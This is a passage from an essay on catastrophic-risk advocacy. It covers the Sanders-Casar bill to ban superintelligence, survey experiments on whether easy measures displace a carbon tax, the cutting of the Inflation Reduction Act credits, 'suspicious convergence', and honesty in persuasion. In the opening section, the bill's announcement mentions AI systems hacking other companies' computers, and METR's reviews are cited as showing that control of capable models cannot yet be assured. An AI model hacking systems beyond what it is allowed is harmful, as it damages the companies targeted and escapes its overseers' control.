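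On Baum's account, a measure this costly might need an appeal to the far future, but its sponsors hardly make one. Casar said in the announcement *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, that superintelligence could risk "the security, freedom, and lives of Americans". The announcement also cited recent cases of AI systems hacking into other companies' computers, and pointed to AI-designed viruses as a sign that someone could use AI to make a weapon that kills tens of millions.

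Whether people alive today would gain from the ban depends mostly on how likely they think a catastrophe is. If the ban lowered each American's chance of dying in the next decade by one percentage point, it would save 3.3 million lives on average. At $7 million per life, that is worth about $23 trillion, or most of a year's US economic output. If the ban lowered the chance by only a hundredth of a point, the benefit would be about $230 billion, and an economist could easily conclude that the lost medicines and income were worth more. People who agree about how much future generations matter can therefore still disagree completely about the ban.

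Some employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill, as Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely result of the current path. Their support is good evidence that they are sincere, because a ban would probably hurt their careers, but it is weak evidence of how many of their colleagues agree.

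Opponents think the bill would require a larger sacrifice than its sponsors admit. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that it would outlaw systems already in use. The bill prohibits developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with one or more of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors said in their publicity that today's models can already automate such research. If Reason's reading is correct, customers would lose products they now rely on, a much larger sacrifice than going without future ones.

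Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes the AI industry, objects for a different reason. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports a federal AI agency and could accept a pause of several years, but he thinks a permanent ban by the United States alone would guarantee that it fell behind. Sanders answers that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and the bill would direct the government to seek international agreements. The comparison only partly supports his case, because that treaty bound both countries at once, whereas the bill would bind American companies first.

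Marcus prefers wording by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, which would let companies build more powerful systems once they had shown a capable independent authority, with high assurance, that they could control them. Unlike a permanent ban, this would give companies a commercial reason to solve the safety problem, since the first to satisfy the authority could sell the product. But somebody has to judge the evidence, and METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest that nobody yet knows how to give high assurance about a very capable model.

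The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress of 2026. According to Reason, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" in November for the next Congress that would cover only recursive self-improvement (AI that designs and builds better AI), and he thought it might attract some Republicans. A narrower ban would not affect the products most customers use now, but it would still take away something the leading companies badly want, because they already use AI to speed up their own research.

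### Do easy measures displace hard ones?

Legislators who want to appear active on AI can vote for a reporting requirement instead of a ban. Proposing the easy measure could leave the world less safe if it makes the hard one seem unnecessary.

Researchers tested this possibility for climate policy in six experiments. The hard measure was a tax of $40 per ton of carbon dioxide. The easy one was a nudge, a small change in how a choice is presented that doesn't restrict people's options. It would enroll households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. In the first experiment, 70% of participants supported the tax when it was the only policy on offer, but only 55% did when the nudge was also available, even though they could choose both.

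| Experiment and comparison | People compared | Support for the tax without the nudge | Support with the nudge available or offered first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: tax alone, or tax and nudge | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Second: same choice | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Second: costs of the tax spelled out | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Third: costs of the tax spelled out | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Third: nudge about pensions instead of energy | 400 | 44% | 44% |
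| Fourth: tax first, or nudge first | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| Fifth: same, with graduates of a public policy school | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| Sixth: same as the fourth | 379 | 70% | 60% |

Chance could explain some of the smaller drops individually, but the combined effect is clear. The pension nudge had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so participants were not simply reluctant to choose two policies. Asking about the tax first did not lower support for the nudge either. The graduates are an important group because more than half had held jobs in which they influenced public policy. They were no more resistant than anyone else.

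Participants generally thought the nudge was at least as effective as the tax, which is badly wrong. In the sixth experiment, the researchers told one group that the nudge would have only a small effect on total emissions, and 72% of that group supported the tax. They told another group that the government could use the tax revenue to cut other taxes, and 73% of that group supported it. Neither message significantly changed support for the nudge. An advocate can therefore be honest about how little an easy measure does without losing support for it.

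These were hypothetical choices in a survey, and a drop in public support is different from a drop in the chance that a legislature acts. How much the displacement matters also depends on how close the hard measure is to passing. Suppose an easy measure removes 1 unit of risk, and a hard one would remove 10 but has a 20% chance of adoption. If passing the easy measure cuts that chance to 15%, the average loss is half a unit, which is less than the 1 unit gained. If it cuts the chance to 5%, the average loss is 1.5 units, which is more than the gain. But if the hard measure had only a 5% chance to begin with, the average loss can't exceed half a unit, so passing the easy measure still reduces risk overall. Displacement is therefore a serious worry for a carbon tax that is a few votes short, but a minor one for a superintelligence ban that has almost no votes.

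### Building supporters for the next step

Some political scientists expect easy measures to build support for harder ones. In *Winning Coalitions for Climate Policy* (2015), Jonas Meckling and colleagues argued that clean energy subsidies build up an industry whose companies and workers then lobby for stricter policy. California began requiring utilities to buy renewable power in 2002, passed a law in 2006 to limit greenhouse gases, and opened a carbon market several years later. In 2010, oil companies paid for a ballot measure to suspend the 2006 law, and investors in clean technology helped fund the campaign that defeated it. DuPont's change of position on CFCs fits the same pattern, since earlier limits had pushed American producers to work on substitutes.

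Survey experiments can't test this mechanism, because it depends on investments, such as new factories, that participants don't make during a survey. An easy measure could weaken support for a hard one this year but create allies who make the hard one possible ten years later.

The clean-energy tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 were a very large test of the idea that a policy gains defenders by creating jobs. The law paid companies to build wind farms, solar farms, battery factories and much else, and paid households to buy electric cars. No Republican in Congress voted for it, but most of the factory investment that followed went to Republican-held districts, so the credits should have been safe if the idea was right.

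The Inflation Reduction Act's clean-energy tax credits did win some Republican supporters. In August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their leaders not to repeal all the credits, and in March 2025, 21 signed a similar letter. Four Republican senators also warned against full repeal. Congress still cut the credits heavily in July 2025.

| Credit | What the 2025 law did |
|---|---|
| Electric cars | Ended it after September 30, 2025 |
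| Home solar panels and insulation | Ended it after December 31, 2025 |
| Wind and solar farms | Limited it to projects that began construction by July 4, 2026, or enter service by the end of 2027 |
| Nuclear, geothermal and battery storage | Kept it into the 2030s, with new limits on Chinese suppliers |
| Factories for clean-energy parts | Kept most of it into the early 2030s, but ended it for wind parts after 2027 |
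| Capturing carbon dioxide | Kept it, and raised the payment for carbon dioxide used to extract oil |

The House passed the final bill by 218 votes to 214, so two more Republican defections would have defeated it. The 21 Republicans who signed the letter had more than enough votes to save the credits, but the bill also contained tax cuts worth trillions of dollars and was the president's main legislative goal. Under the adoption condition, a factory in the district was only one part of what a member stood to gain or lose.

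The defenders did win some changes. An earlier House version would have given wind and solar projects only 60 days to begin construction, but senators including Chuck Grassley of Iowa, which gets most of its electricity from wind, and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska obtained a year. Lobbying also helps explain which provisions survived. Manufacturers, nuclear operators and oil companies each had a lot at stake and employed lobbyists to protect it, while the people who might buy an electric car next year had no organization.

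The surviving parts are less useful for the climate than the original package. Factories still receive subsidies to make batteries, but fewer Americans have a reason to buy electric cars. Princeton University's REPEAT Project estimated in July 2025 that the cuts would raise US greenhouse gas emissions by about 190 million tonnes in 2030 and 470 million in 2035, the latter equal to roughly 8% of current US emissions.

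Three years may have been too short, since many of the planned factories had not opened when Congress voted. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik found that reforms last when they change an industry so much that it is hard to go back. Airline deregulation lasted because it reshaped the airlines, while the tax reform of 1986 eroded because Congress could easily put the old loopholes back. Congress can also easily end a tax credit, since that takes only one vote, though it can't undo the wind farms already built.

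### Suspicious convergence

Advocates of win-win measures have a reason to distrust their own conclusions. Gregory Lewis illustrates the problem in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* with an invented opera lover, Oliver, who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When a friend says that she cares more about human welfare, he replies that the opera is best for that too. He could be right, but that would be a remarkable coincidence. More likely, he is looking for reasons to support the opera because he loves it.

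If two goals are unrelated and there are 100 options, the chance that the same option is best for both is 1%. The chance is higher if the goals are related, but usually not by much. People who run fast also tend to throw far, yet the best sprinter is hardly ever the best discus thrower, because champions train for one event at the expense of others. It is less surprising for one option to be best for both goals when there are few options or the goals are almost the same.

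A government can find plenty of measures that both clean the air and help stabilize the climate, but the measure that does the most for health is unlikely to be the one that does the most for the climate. Replacing coal with gas cuts air pollution about fifteenfold but only about halves carbon dioxide emissions. Removing sulfur from diesel is one of the best ways to clean the air, but it does little for the climate.

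Baum comes close to Oliver's claim in writing that measures with present benefits will often achieve "the largest GCR reduction relative to effort spent" (GCR is global catastrophic risk). The qualifier "relative to effort spent" makes this more believable, because a measure that people already want takes less effort to promote. A claim that popular measures also remove the most risk in total would be much more suspicious. Even the weaker claim can fail, as the popular but redundant measure in the second section shows.

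Lewis suggests watching for beliefs that should have changed and didn't. Suppose someone has campaigned for hospital funding for ten years, becomes convinced that engineered pandemics could end civilization, and concludes that hospital funding is the best response. An honest search for the best response would start from the pandemic risk and compare hospital funding with laboratory safety, vaccines and early detection. If hospital funding still compared well, the campaigner could then ask which kind helps most in an extreme pandemic. A campaigner who keeps asking for exactly the same things as before has probably not made that search.

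Bias doesn't prove a claim false, and Lewis warns that accusations of bias are easy to make and hard to settle. He also thinks the best option for one goal will probably be "pretty good" for another. That is enough for a win-win measure, and it gives people with different goals a reason to support each other's work.

### Telling people why

Baum responds to worries about motive by arguing that the far future "does not care why people acted to help it". He adds that it can be disrespectful to expect people to drop everything because some research found the far future more important, and that most people will probably see helping the far future as at least a nice bonus.

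A decision-maker's motives for adopting a measure don't change its results. Protecting a missile from surprise attack lowers the risk of war whatever the general's reasons for doing it. But the people an advocate tries to persuade may care a great deal why the advocate is talking to them.

Winning votes on other issues for the sake of climate policy tests this. Baum and Barrett have the Democrats in mind, but add that the choice of party should also depend on its position on other catastrophic risks and perhaps other matters.

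Suppose a climate group supports a Democratic candidate by paying for advertisements about the price of medicine. If the candidate would make medicine cheaper, the group has given voters a true reason that matters to them. If the group privately thinks the candidate's health policy is worse than the opponent's, it is deceiving them. The case is harder if the group has no view on medicine and hasn't looked into it. Its advertisements might be accurate, but only by luck, and voters would be wrong to treat the group as a reliable guide.

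Advocates can check whether a campaign would still work if listeners knew who had paid for it and why. An official who learns that a hotline's supporters fear human extinction still has the same reasons to want the hotline. But voters who learn that a climate group paid for a health advertisement may feel used, and opponents will tell them. Advocates don't have to explain the far-future argument at every meeting, but they should answer truthfully when asked.

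Hiding a policy's purpose can also leave it without defenders, because voters are unlikely to defend a policy they haven't heard of. The 2022 law was named after inflation and combined the energy credits with lower drug prices, which helped it pass. A year later, about seven in ten Americans said in a Washington Post–University of Maryland poll that they had heard little or nothing about it, and President Biden said he wished he had chosen a different name. Nobody can show that a more honest title would have saved the credits.

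Financial appeals can also be weaker than they seem. In *Nonprice Incentives and Energy Conservation* (2015), Asensio and Delmas sent weekly messages about electricity use to households in Los Angeles and followed 118 homes. Messages about pollution and its links to childhood asthma and cancer cut electricity use by 8% compared with a control group, and by up to 19% in families with children. Messages about saving money produced no lasting cut. But households stood to save only a few dollars a month, and the health message appealed partly to parents' concern for their own children, so the experiment doesn't show that moral appeals work better than financial ones when the sums are large.

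Two other experiments had similar results. Bolderdijk and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing the effectiveness of monetary versus moral motives in environmental campaigning*, offered drivers at a gas station a free tire check, which saves fuel. More drivers accepted when the sign mentioned the environment than when it mentioned their finances. Evans and colleagues (2013), in *Self-interest and pro-environmental behaviour*, had people read reasons to share car journeys and then observed whether they recycled waste paper. People who read environmental reasons recycled more than those who read financial ones, but adding the financial reasons to the environmental ones removed this increase.

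All of these behaviors are small and easy, so the results don't contradict the case for giving a ministry or a company a real gain. But they suggest that someone who insulates a house only to save money has no reason to do anything else for the climate, and will stop when the savings do. Baum expects the measures that require the most sacrifice to need people who find the far future inspiring, and notes that hardly anyone has studied how to inspire people in this way. If advocates spend decades talking only about other benefits, they may find few such people when a sacrifice becomes necessary.
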